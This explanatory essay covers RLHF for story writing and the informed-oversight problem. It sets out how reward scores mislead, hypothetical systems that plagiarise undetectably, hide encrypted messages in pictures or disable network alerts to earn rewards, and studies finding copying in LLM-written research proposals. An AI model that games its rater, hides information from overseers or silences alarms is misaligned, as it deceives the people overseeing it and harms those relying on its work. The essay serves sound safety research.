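# Training story-writing models on scores, and rating work that a human cannot fully assess

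## How a model is trained on scores, and how a score can mislead

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and it writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. It is first trained to predict text that people have already written. It can then continue a story, but it has learned what usually comes next, which may or may not be good. Developers therefore add later stages of training. In one, called reinforcement learning, the model writes, a reader scores the result, and the training procedure shifts the model's probabilities towards text that scores well. When the scores come from people's judgments, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

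RLHF is now one of several training methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it beside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates prepared answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. No program can check whether a story is good, so a story's score is always a person's opinion or a prediction of one. Lambert accordingly calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". Relying on opinion becomes a problem when the person giving it cannot fully assess the work.

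### From comparisons to a trained story writer

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes an early version of the procedure. One of the tasks was to continue passages from books. The researchers took a general language model and trained it further on a collection of books, so that it wrote something like fiction. This starting model then produced four continuations of the same passage, and a person picked the best. The model being trained is called the policy, and the person who judges its output is called the rater.

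Raters are asked to choose between outputs instead of marking each out of ten because Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful. But comparisons don't record how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one kind of output always looks worth 1 to the rater. Another looks worth 10 in 40 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, when the rater overlooks its merit. The second kind averages 4 but loses six comparisons in ten, so training on comparisons will favour the first. A story with a quiet merit that most readers miss is at the same disadvantage.

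The policy goes through far more text in training than anyone could pay people to read (two million samples in the 2019 experiments). A second model, the reward model, therefore learns to predict the raters' choices and stands in for them. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r, for a whole text. To connect these numbers with choices, developers use a formula from Bradley and Terry (1952), which *RENEW* (2026) writes as follows for two texts A and B:

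P(rater prefers A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Dividing through by exp r(A) gives the equivalent form in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023):

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted chance that a rater chooses story A depends only on the difference between the two numbers. If they are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A lead of 1 for story A makes it 73 percent, a lead of 2 makes it 88 and a lead of 3 makes it 95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. If the model put the chosen story 2 points behind, it gave that choice a 12 percent chance and the penalty is about 2.1. The penalty would be about 0.13 if the model had put that story 2 points ahead.

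The zero point of such scores is arbitrary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for example, shifted the scale so that summaries written by people averaged zero. More importantly, the gap between two scores measures how predictably raters choose one text over the other, not how much better it is. A slightly clumsy sentence that every rater notices can therefore produce a larger gap than a ruined ending that half of them miss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* interprets the formula as describing a noisy rater, who usually picks the better text but sometimes makes a mistake. Casper and colleagues object that raters may differ because they want different things, and that treating every difference as noise favors the majority's preferences.

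In the last step the policy writes, the reward model scores each finished text, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of the tokens that led to high scores. The policy does not receive the bare score, however. Ziegler and colleagues used

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

where π is the probability that the policy now gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a certain story has become a hundred times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 4.6 and the policy loses 4.6β from its reward. The average of this logarithm over everything the policy writes is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, hence the name KL penalty.

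According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps it near the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. For the book passages, where raters judged only style, the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models trained this way often end up writing nonsense that scores well. But the penalty offers limited protection. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on quality in their experiments as stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

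In some variants of this procedure, developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes and refit the reward model to them. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In other variants, a language model makes the judgments. In all of them, errors in the judgments carry over into the trained policy.

### What the rater misses

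A score misleads when it differs from the story's true quality. As a working definition, true quality is the score that the same rater would give with all the relevant facts and enough time to weigh them. This does not settle questions of taste, since two fully informed readers may still disagree. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates between 63 and 77 percent from three well-known RLHF projects. Careful raters can disagree too. In the summary experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their raters closely, raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

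RLHF depends on the assumption, stated in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Many people who could not write a good story can recognise one. But judging a story may be easier than writing one and still be too hard for the person judging, and the judgment can go wrong in three ways.

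**The rater lacks facts.** Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained on ratings from people who saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, which looked the same on screen. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because the images did not show whether the hand had grasped the object. A reader who knows nothing about the period of a historical story has a similar problem, because invented and researched details look alike on the page.

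**Raters have limited time.** Their attention fades, and those who earn a fixed sum per item have a reason to hurry. Facts on the page can't inform a rating if the rater has no time to find them. More time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries of passages with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. "Enough time to weigh them", in the working definition, therefore has to mean that the rater succeeds in weighing them, which a longer deadline does not guarantee.

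**Presentation affects ratings.** A confident tone can get a wrong answer a better rating. The effect of length is harder to interpret, because a longer summary may also cover more. The models of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and raters liked them. When the researchers corrected for length, the preference for the larger model's summaries over human-written ones dropped by about 5 percent, to roughly 65 percent, but presentation may not account for the whole drop. Polish in fiction raises the same doubt, since it is partly decoration and partly what readers come for.

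### Errors of the rater and errors of the imitation

All three shortfalls come from the rater, but the reward model can add its own errors even when every rating is right. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between the reward model and the raters' labels from the gap between those labels and what people actually want. Answer length shows how the first gap can arise. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and keep doing so for answers far longer than any it has seen, even though raters would lose patience with them.

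In principle, showing the high-scoring story to the original raters separates the two kinds of error. If they dislike it, the reward model has imitated them badly, and more or fresher comparisons should help. If they like it but a better-informed reader does not, the reward model may have imitated them very well, and collecting more of the same ratings will only make it reproduce their mistaken judgment more closely. This is why Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it, since a good result shows that the policy has learned to please those people.

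Casper and colleagues group the known problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative, biased or malicious raters; mistakes from haste; raters who see only part of the picture; skewed choice of examples | Work too hard to judge; raters whom the output misleads; cost against quality of feedback; richness against efficiency of feedback |
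| Reward model | Difficulty of testing the reward model | Values that do not fit into one reward function; wrong generalisation from correct labels; reward hacking (a high score by a route that does not serve the task) |
| Policy | Unstable training; weakness against adversaries; biases left from the first training; mode collapse (outputs narrowing to a few similar ones) | Failure in new situations despite correct rewards; a tendency to seek power |
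| Reward model and policy together | Data that shift as the policy changes; too long a wait between fresh ratings | None listed |

Missing facts and haste are classed here as tractable problems, and persuasive presentation as a fundamental one. Calling missing facts tractable makes sense when somebody can supply them, for example by adding a second camera, but seems optimistic when nobody involved in the rating has them or knows to look for them.

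### A score made of quality and surface appeal

A small calculation shows what happens when a policy, or an editor with a pile of manuscripts, selects for a score of this kind. Let each story's score be the sum of two parts:

score = quality + surface appeal

Surface appeal means whatever moves the rater without being quality. Assume that the two parts are independent and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. The expected quality of a story with score s is then

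s × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(appeal))

where the variance, var, measures how widely a part differs from story to story. The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of quality from score. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of the formula and read it as a division of effort, in which selection goes partly into the real goal and partly into noise, in proportion to their variances.

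Suppose quality and appeal each have a variance of 1. A story that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected appeal of 2. If the variance of appeal is four times as large, the expected quality falls to 0.8 and the expected appeal rises to 3.2. Selecting for high scores raises both, but mostly the one that varies more. This happens even if the rater cares about quality. If the candidate stories are all about equally good but differ widely in polish, polish determines which one scores highest.

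The formula also explains why scores that are accurate on average are too high for the top stories. The appeal part averages zero over all stories but well above zero among the winners, because a story that happens to have high appeal is more likely to win. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting a basketball team on height alone, and points out that correcting the estimate does not necessarily improve the choice. In the first example, someone who knows the variances can predict quality correctly by halving every score, but the stories stay in the same order and the same one wins.

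If the rater picks the highest-scoring of a hundred stories, the gap between score and quality grows. The highest of a hundred draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). With equal variances, the winner scores about 3.5 and has a quality of about 1.8. With the larger variance in appeal, it scores about 5.6 and has a quality of about 1.1. The worse rating method produces higher scores but a poorer story, so someone who watched only the scores would keep the wrong rater. A rater who saw only quality would have picked a story with a quality of about 2.5. The proportion lost depends on the correlation between score and quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives this correlation as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the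 variance of the goal. The correlation is 0.71 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

The example understates how badly a score can mislead. However large the variance of appeal, the fraction stays above zero, so a higher score always means somewhat higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula, but they measured real quality falling while the score still rose, so they infer that something else was also at work. One possible explanation is that quality and appeal are not independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, replace the fraction with (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which measures how far the two vary together. They assume that quality varies more than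 the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Under normal distributions, the same expression also applies when the error varies more than quality. If a = 1, b = 4, and polish comes somewhat at the expense of substance, with a correlation of −0.5, then c is −1, the fraction is zero, and a high score carries no information about quality. At a correlation of −0.75, the fraction is −0.25, and the higher-scoring story is on average the worse one.

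The other candidate is the shape of the error distribution. Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution, but a heavy-tailed one occasionally produces enormous errors, and a search for the highest score then finds them. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to accompany low quality. In that case, expected quality falls towards its lowest possible value as the required score rises. Human raters probably do not make such large errors on a single story, but a reward model might when it scores text unlike anything in its training data. A policy that generates millions of texts also has many chances to produce an odd phrase that earns an absurdly high score.

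## The thought experiment of the story that may be plagiarised

A careful reader might see through polish and lucky phrasing, but some facts that affect a story's quality can't be found in its text. In 2016 a few AI safety researchers used an imagined story-writing system to argue that such facts can lead a rater to misjudge a story, even if the rater is cleverer than the system and has plenty of time to read.

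Jessica Taylor gave one version in a talk at EA Global 2016, an effective altruism conference. At the time, Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (February 2017) is the written form of the talk. In Taylor's version, a system writes a story, and a human rewards it according to how good the story is. Taylor notes that in real life the output could be a plan for curing cancer. Reinforcement learning gives the system the objective of writing a story that the human will probably score highly. That objective is equivalent to writing a good story only if the human understands the system's work well enough to reward it correctly.

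Taylor describes three ways a system could earn a score it does not deserve, each requiring less ability than the one before. A system much smarter than the human might manipulate or coerce the human into giving a bad story a high score. A less capable system might plagiarise, since copying a text takes less work than searching a large pool of texts for the original. Even a system below human level might hide a secret message in the story, because inserting one can be quick even when finding it would be impractically slow.

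*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes much the same thought experiment, in which a system learns from human novels and is supposed to write original ones. It adds that the system might apply a simple rewriting scheme to an existing novel, so that a text search finds no match. Anyone who compared the two novels side by side would notice the copying, but the human has not been told which novel to compare.

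If copied novels score well, training makes copying more probable, even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone. The copied novel may be excellent to read. Its true quality is low only because a rater who wanted original work would mark it down if they knew where it came from. Reading it more slowly would not reveal the copying, because the rater has not seen the original.

### The game between writer and overseer

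Taylor's example goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was at OpenAI when MIRI published the talk. In his March 2016 blog post *The informed oversight problem*, he imagined a system that can use a library and must write an original critical analysis of a topic. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders uses this example but makes the library so large that the person checking the analysis can look at only a small fraction of it.

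Christiano reduced the situation to a game between two players, A and B. A is the policy. B does the rater's job, but the literature calls it the overseer because it may be a person, a team or another program.

1. A receives an input x, such as a topic, and produces an output y.
2. B examines x and y and pays A a reward, B(x, y).
3. The training procedure searches for a version of A that earns high rewards.

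The aim is a high value of U(x, y), the true quality. Christiano wanted a training procedure whose result maximises U "to the best of A's ability". A mediocre writer may therefore hand in a mediocre analysis, but B's rewards should not lead A to produce something worse, by the standard of U, than it could have written.

Informed oversight is the problem of setting those rewards correctly when A knows things about y that B does not. Here, A knows a fact if the fact helped to determine what A produced, or if A's internal workings contain it in a form that can affect its choices. A program that copies chapter three of a novel knows the source in this sense, whether or not it has anything like a belief about it.

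Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, states that the game works only if B's score is an efficient estimate of U relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict B's mistakes. Suppose an original story is worth 6 and B gives it 6. A copied story is worth 2 to anyone who knows the source, but B does not know the source and gives it 9. A policy that has learned this will copy. Now suppose B's scores are too high or too low by 3 at random. A cannot tell which way the error will go, so on average it still scores highest by writing the better story. Unlike an editor who picks a winner after seeing the scores, a policy chooses what to write before it is scored, so it benefits only from errors that recur often enough for it to learn them in training.

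One might expect a sufficiently clever B to make no such errors, since B can write stories at least as good as A's and can follow any argument A can construct. Taylor and colleagues identify this as a key assumption behind proposals for "approval-directed" systems, which do whatever a trusted human would rate highly after some thought. These proposals depend on a smarter agent being able to supervise a simpler one when given time to deliberate.

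The assumption fails because being smarter than A, and even being able to plagiarise more skilfully, does not tell B which of many possible things A did. If the library holds a million books, A can open one and copy it, but B sees only the finished text and has to consider them all. Even if B can read a thousand books in the time A takes to read one, that is only 0.1% of the library.

Arbital's page has another example, a sudoku puzzle with many solutions. A solves the whole grid but shows B only part of it, and the part has value only if it belongs to some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but B's solutions mostly disagree with the squares A has filled in, which proves nothing either way. A can resolve this by showing B the rest of the grid. A comment on Arbital's page points out that this doesn't work for hidden messages, because there is no short proof that a picture is free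 of them. Plagiarism has the same difficulty. Producing the source quickly proves that a story is copied, but there is no short proof that a story is original, because that is a claim about every book in the library. An honest writer therefore has no proof to show the overseer, and only the plagiarist has the proof of plagiarism and would lose by revealing it. The comment describes the remaining problem as how to draw out the arguments against an output.

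### An oracle with a trillion questions

Christiano also stated the problem as a mathematical toy model, which Saunders and Arbital both restate with variations. It replaces the library with an oracle, a black box that takes in one string of symbols and returns another. The same input always gives the same output, but the outputs look random, and the only way to find an input that produces a given output is to try inputs one at a time.

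Suppose that questions are strings of 40 binary digits and answers are strings of 100, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible questions. A must hand in a 100-digit string that is not one of the oracle's answers. The honest method is to toss a coin 100 times, because so few of the possible strings are answers that a random one will almost certainly not be among them. To cheat, A asks the oracle one question and hands in the reply. Both methods give B a string that looks random. Even if B can ask the oracle a million questions for A's one, the chance that B asks A's question is only about one in a million. B therefore has to give almost the same reward for honest and dishonest work, and no reward based on the string alone can discourage the cheating.

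Taylor and colleagues use pictures of cats to make the same point about hidden messages. The last binary digits of each pixel's brightness barely affect how a picture looks, and in an ordinary picture they would be random. A system could replace them with an encrypted message to a third party, which would also look random to anyone without the key. An overseer without the key, however intelligent, could not tell the altered picture from an ordinary one. Taylor and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible, but it is useful because it shows plainly how much harder it can be to detect something than to do it.

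Real plagiarism is easier to catch than the toy model suggests. Books resemble one another in ways that oracle answers do not, and a library can be indexed. With a searchable copy of every text, an overseer can find a copied paragraph in seconds. The difficulty then depends much more on how well the plagiarist has disguised the passage than on how many books there are. The example from Taylor and colleagues needs its rewriting scheme because the overseer could otherwise just search for the passage. An index helps less with a borrowed plot or structure, because there may be no phrase to search for.

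A record of what A looked at would help even more. Christiano distinguished two cases for a system that paints. If the system consults an external store of pictures while it works, the overseer can check which ones it looked at. If training has left properties of particular pictures in the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), there is no such record, and recovering the information would require new techniques. Language models are normally in the second case. They learn from texts during training and write without consulting them, so even the people who built the model can find it hard to establish the source of a passage.

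### A report to go with the story

As a remedy, Christiano suggested that A produce both the output y and a report r that helps B evaluate it. For the story, Taylor and colleagues propose that the report list the literary works the story refers to or copies from. If the list is complete, B needs to compare the story with a dozen books instead of a million. They want the report to be as informative as possible, even when it lowers the story's score by revealing plagiarism.

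Taylor and colleagues leave open what kind of report would be broad enough to work in general. A list of sources would expose copying but not a hidden message, and a report designed to expose both might miss some third offence that nobody has thought of. It is also unclear why A would fill in the report truthfully. According to MIRI, someone at Taylor's talk asked whether the report would raise the same concerns as the story.

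The obvious answer is to pay for information. B estimates how much the report helped in judging the story, calls this quantity Info, and rewards A with

B(x, y) + λ · Info

where λ (lambda) sets how much a point of information is worth compared with a point of quality. Christiano found that this does not work. If λ is small, A does better to leave the sources out. If λ is large, A does better to write derivative work, because a story with many borrowings gives the report more to disclose.

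Suppose B gives the original story a 6, and the copied story a 9 if B does not learn its source or a 2 if B does. A could also write a pastiche of dozens of existing works. B would give it only a 3, but its list of sources would be long, accurate and very informative.

| What A hands in | B | Info | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Copied story, source left out | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
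| Copied story, source listed | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Pastiche, all sources listed | 3 | 10 | 4 | 13 |

When λ is below 0.6, A gets the highest reward by copying a story without disclosing it. Above 0.6, the pastiche gets the highest reward. The original story never does, because the undisclosed copy beats it by the same amount whatever the value of λ. Awarding Info for an honest statement that the story has no sources would not help the original, because A can attach the same statement to the copied story, and B, who does not know the source, would have to reward both.

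The reward fails because a single number rewards both disclosing things and having things to disclose. Christiano therefore considered training the two outputs on separate objectives. B's evaluation, made with access to the report, would determine the story's reward, and the value of the information would determine the report's reward. Drawing on many sources would then no longer raise the story's reward, so the pastiche would lose its advantage, and withholding information to protect the story would not raise the report's reward.

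But under this arrangement, a copied story earns 9 only if the report does not name its source, so training favours stories whose borrowings the report does not reveal. Whether the report can reveal them depends on whether the part of the system that writes it has access to what the story-writing part used. If the two parts are separate models, the reporting model is a second overseer with the same million books to check. If they are one model with two outputs, the model may contain the information, but the report will not necessarily use it. Training could even favour a way of writing stories that makes the source harder to recover. Taylor and colleagues describe combining the two objectives, so that B rates the story well given the report and finds the report informative given the story, as a plausible direction for research. They do not claim to know how to train a system to do this.

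Measuring Info is a separate problem. B can give credit only for information that B can confirm or use. A report that lists ten thousand novels, including the one that A copied, is complete but nearly useless. A short list of real but minor influences looks helpful even though it leaves out the novel that A copied.

### An overseer who remembers

Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, tried to remove the conflict between story and report by letting the overseer, B, learn from one round to the next. B scores each story before reading its report, but draws on all earlier reports. A also earns a reward for the report, but only for information that B did not already have and could not have worked out.

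The first time A hands in a copied story, it also explains how it copied. The story still scores 9, because B has not yet read the explanation, and the explanation earns a reward for being new. The second time, B recognises the trick, so the story scores badly, and the explanation is no longer new. A has no reason to save its explanation for later, because training treats each story as a separate episode and A gains nothing now from rewards in future episodes. In Saunders's scheme, A therefore loses nothing by confessing, and each confession stops the same trick from working again.

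How quickly this works depends on what the overseer can learn from each explanation. If A reports that it copied a particular novel, B can rule out only one book in a million, and A can copy another. B learns more if A reports that it translates foreign novels and changes the names, because B can then start checking for that whole class of thefts. Saunders requires explanations of this general sort, but admits that the scheme makes them hard to train, since each kind earns a high reward only once. He also admits that a system may learn to carry out a deception before it learns to explain it, and that until it can explain the deception, the overseer cannot tell that anything is wrong. The scheme does not catch deceptions that have no general explanation. It seems better suited to a small number of recurring tricks than to copying from a large library.

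### Rare checks and large penalties

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight* accepts that B will rarely catch A and compensates by making the penalty large. Saunders takes this idea from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow more severe as it becomes less certain.

B reads the finished work beside a random selection of books from the library. If the selection happens to include the source, B recognises the copying and A pays a penalty K. Otherwise A keeps its reward. If a copied work earns g when it goes undetected and the chance of detection is p, A's expected reward for copying is

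(1 − p) · g − p · K

which is negative whenever K is larger than g(1 − p)/p. Suppose that B reads ten books out of a million, so that p is one in 100,000, and that a copied story earns 9. A penalty of a little over 900,000 is then enough to make copying a losing bet. The original story still earns 6, and A should write it. B does not need to read more of the library, only to have some chance of finding the right book.

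In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that a reinforcement learner learns expected rewards from the rewards it receives, not from a description of the rules. With these numbers, a system would copy 100,000 stories on average before it met its first penalty, and training would reinforce copying nearly every time. The critic said that to estimate the average reward of an action to within ε, a system needs about Var(R)/ε² examples, where Var(R) is the variance of the reward. A penalty of 900,000 that arrives once in 100,000 cases has a variance of about 8.1 million. Learning the average to within one point would therefore take about 8 million copied stories, four times as many samples as the policies of Ziegler and colleagues produced in training. If checks are rarer, the penalty has to be larger and learning takes longer.

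Saunders answered that developers could show the system prepared examples of plagiarism and the penalties they deserve. The critic replied that the examples would not distinguish a rule against plagiarism from a rule against the particular methods shown. This is a serious weakness, because the scheme is meant to handle offences that the overseer has not foreseen. Saunders also suggested building a system that estimates the chance and the cost of detection for itself and calculates the result. This might work, but the system would be a different kind of learner from the one in the game.

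Penalties of this size also affect honest writers. Saunders considers a system that must choose between analysing Shakespeare and analysing an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that an original essay may resemble an existing book by accident, and each such book raises the chance of a penalty. The system will favour the blog post even if the essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. When it is unsure whether something is forbidden, it will also favour versions that would be hard to detect. Saunders proposes dividing the penalty by the actual chance of detection in each case, so that the expected penalty depends only on the probability of having done something forbidden, whether detection is easy or hard. He concedes that B would not usually know this chance and suggests using a cautious lower estimate.

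False alarms are even more damaging. If B wrongly identifies an original story as a copy once in 100,000 times, an honest writer loses an average of 9 points to the 900,000-point penalty, more than the 6 that the story earned. The false-alarm rate must therefore be well below the detection rate, which is already tiny. That is realistic for verbatim copying, since long identical passages hardly ever arise by chance, but not for borrowed ideas, since two writers can easily arrive at the same plot.

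The critic acknowledged that the scheme has one clear merit. B is more likely to detect plagiarism if it can watch A use the library or read part of A's memory, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of detection is presumably somewhat easier to achieve than a ninety percent chance. But B then needs to understand how A works internally, which is the same uncertain requirement that Christiano's original approach had.

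### Whether original art is worth the trouble

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who takes part in many online debates on AI alignment, told Christiano that he had never understood the motivation for the problem, because he did not see why it was important for an AI to create original art. He asked for an example with higher stakes. His doubt is reasonable, since a plagiarised story wrongs the original author and cheats the reader but does little harm compared with what alignment researchers usually worry about.

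Christiano replied with the example of a system that defends a computer network. Its owner gives it a high reward when there seems to have been no attack. Training then searches for actions that lead the owner to conclude that nothing happened, and one such action is to disable whatever would have alerted the owner. Seeing everything the system sees would not solve the problem, because the owner could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not understand which ones matter. As in the library example, the overseer sees the output but lacks a fact that determines its value, which here could be that an attack succeeded.

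Dai then asked why the overseer could not give a low rating to anything it did not understand. Christiano answered that this would exclude actions that work well for reasons that are hard to discover. In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse whatever they do not understand and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. The problem with refusal is even clearer for stories, because no author can prove that a manuscript is original, and an editor who required proof would have to reject every manuscript.

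Dai also suggested that the overseer could ask how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. Christiano replied that people who reach a sophisticated decision themselves normally know why it works, unless they found it by luck or by a very powerful search, whereas an overseer who receives someone else's decision may not. He added that an overseer sometimes trusts an action merely because similar actions worked before, which brings back the same risk. Dai doubted that this set the overseer apart, since people reason in the same way when they make their own decisions. In fiction, an editor reasons this way when commissioning an author because the last five books were good, without knowing how the author wrote them.

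Dai said that he understood the problem a little better but still found it less crisp than others in the field, partly because it lacked a clear motivating example. Christiano's network example answers the complaint about stakes. It works less well as an illustration because it needs an explanation of how the system came to know more than its owner, which Dai asked for. Christiano answered that training adjusts the system over a great deal of data, and that nothing ensures the overseer can extract everything the system has absorbed from it. The plagiarism case needs no such explanation, because it is easy to see how a writer might know which book they copied from.

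### Is judging easier than producing?

Leike and colleagues state the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The thought experiment is a counterexample, but only for originality. Writing an original and gripping novel is hard, and a reader who is gripped by it can easily recognise that it is gripping, but recognising that it is original may be harder than writing it. Since a score for the whole novel combines all such properties, a system can get most of the score through the properties that the rater judges well and cheat on originality, which the rater cannot check.

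Alignment researchers have debated the assumption as it applies to written proposals for making AI safe, which some of them hope to obtain from AI systems. One argument against relying on human judgment starts with the set of all ten-page documents that a human evaluator would consider good proposals. Actually being good is a complicated further condition, and each such condition shrinks the set by an enormous factor, so most proposals that look good must be bad. According to this argument, anyone who searches for a document that looks good will almost certainly find a bad one. The same argument could be made about novels that look original.

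The reply was that the argument, if it worked, would apply equally to human authors. It would imply that nearly everything a person writes to convince a colleague is persuasive and wrong, which is true only to a degree. The argument also ignores the evaluator's skill, and it seems implausible that skill should be irrelevant until the evaluator is almost perfect. The argument's proposer answered that human authors can examine the process that led to their own proposal, and can trust that process instead of the finished document. Someone judging a plagiarised novel lacks exactly this information about how it was written. But the count wrongly treats every document that looks good as equally likely to turn up. Writers and training procedures don't draw documents at random, and what they find depends on which kinds are easiest to reach.

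The same discussion claims that fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that doing the work well rapidly becomes easier in a long evaluation where equally well-informed critics look for holes. This varies with the kind of work, and no experiment supports the claim. It fits the example of the rewritten novel, provided that the longer evaluation goes beyond the manuscript, since an editor who spends the extra weeks rereading the manuscript doesn't make the theft any harder. A thief can get past a quick text search by changing only the wording, but must also change the characters, the order of events and the reasons for them to get past a critic who has found the original and compares the two. Making all those changes takes most of the work of writing a new novel.

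Another participant distinguished two things "judging is easier" might mean. The strong version is that people can recognise bad proposals reliably enough never to accept one. They may also reject many good ones, but this is acceptable because the system can always produce more. If this version were true, training on human ratings would be sufficient, but he thought it unlikely. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, and he was generally optimistic about this. Plagiarism gives some support to the weaker version. Finding the source may take a search through a million books, but once an assistant has found it, anyone can check it with a title and a page number. Debate between models, in which a second system has an incentive to expose the first, also relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. If the assistant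 finds nothing, however, the rater still has a good story and no proof that it is original. Expert reviewers of machine-written research proposals have since faced that situation in practice.

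## Copying that expert reviewers missed

In the closest real test of the plagiarism example, specialists judged research proposals that language models had written. A proposal is worth little if somebody has already published the idea, and, as with the imagined novel, a reader cannot tell that from the text.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had specialists compare ideas from a large language model (LLM) with ideas from other specialists. They recruited 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas; 24 people did both, but never reviewed their own work. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, because such projects are cheap to carry out. A system using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the AI ideas. It looked up related papers, produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic and discarded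 near-duplicates, which left about 200. The model then compared these in pairs, and the winners went to the reviewers. Another step rewrote every idea, human or AI, in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The AI ideas' lead on the overall score, 4.85 to 4.68, could easily be chance. The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the group ranked their ideas at about the top 43 percent of their past ideas.

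The reviewers worked carefully, spending an average of 32 minutes on each review, and in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to an existing paper to argue that an idea was not new. But they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and reviewers of finished papers at two large conferences reached 66 and 72 percent. The overall score correlated strongly with the novelty score (0.73) and barely with the feasibility score (0.10). Ideas that looked new therefore tended to score well, even though half an hour may not be enough to find out whether an idea is new.

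### Looking for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. AI systems wrote all 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 with a cheaper run of the system from the 2024 study. Four more were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten came from The AI Scientist, which produces complete research papers.

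The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5. A 5 meant the whole method matched methods in one or two earlier papers, part by part. A 4 meant a large portion of the document mixed two or three earlier papers. When an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors to ask them to check the claim.

These authors confirmed that seven of the 50 documents were direct copies and five were close borrowings, a total of 24 percent. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the relevant authors about six more claims, which would raise the share to 36 percent if included.

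The true share could be higher, because the experts had limited time and may have missed sources. It could also be lower, because their instructions stated the hypothesis and asked them to support it, and for the new proposals they chose which three out of five to examine. The source authors may also have been quick to see their own work in someone else's, although they lowered the scores of six of the 18 claims they assessed to a 2 or a 3. More importantly, nobody searched human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study cannot show that people borrow less. Credit was missing partly because the template for the proposals had no field for references.

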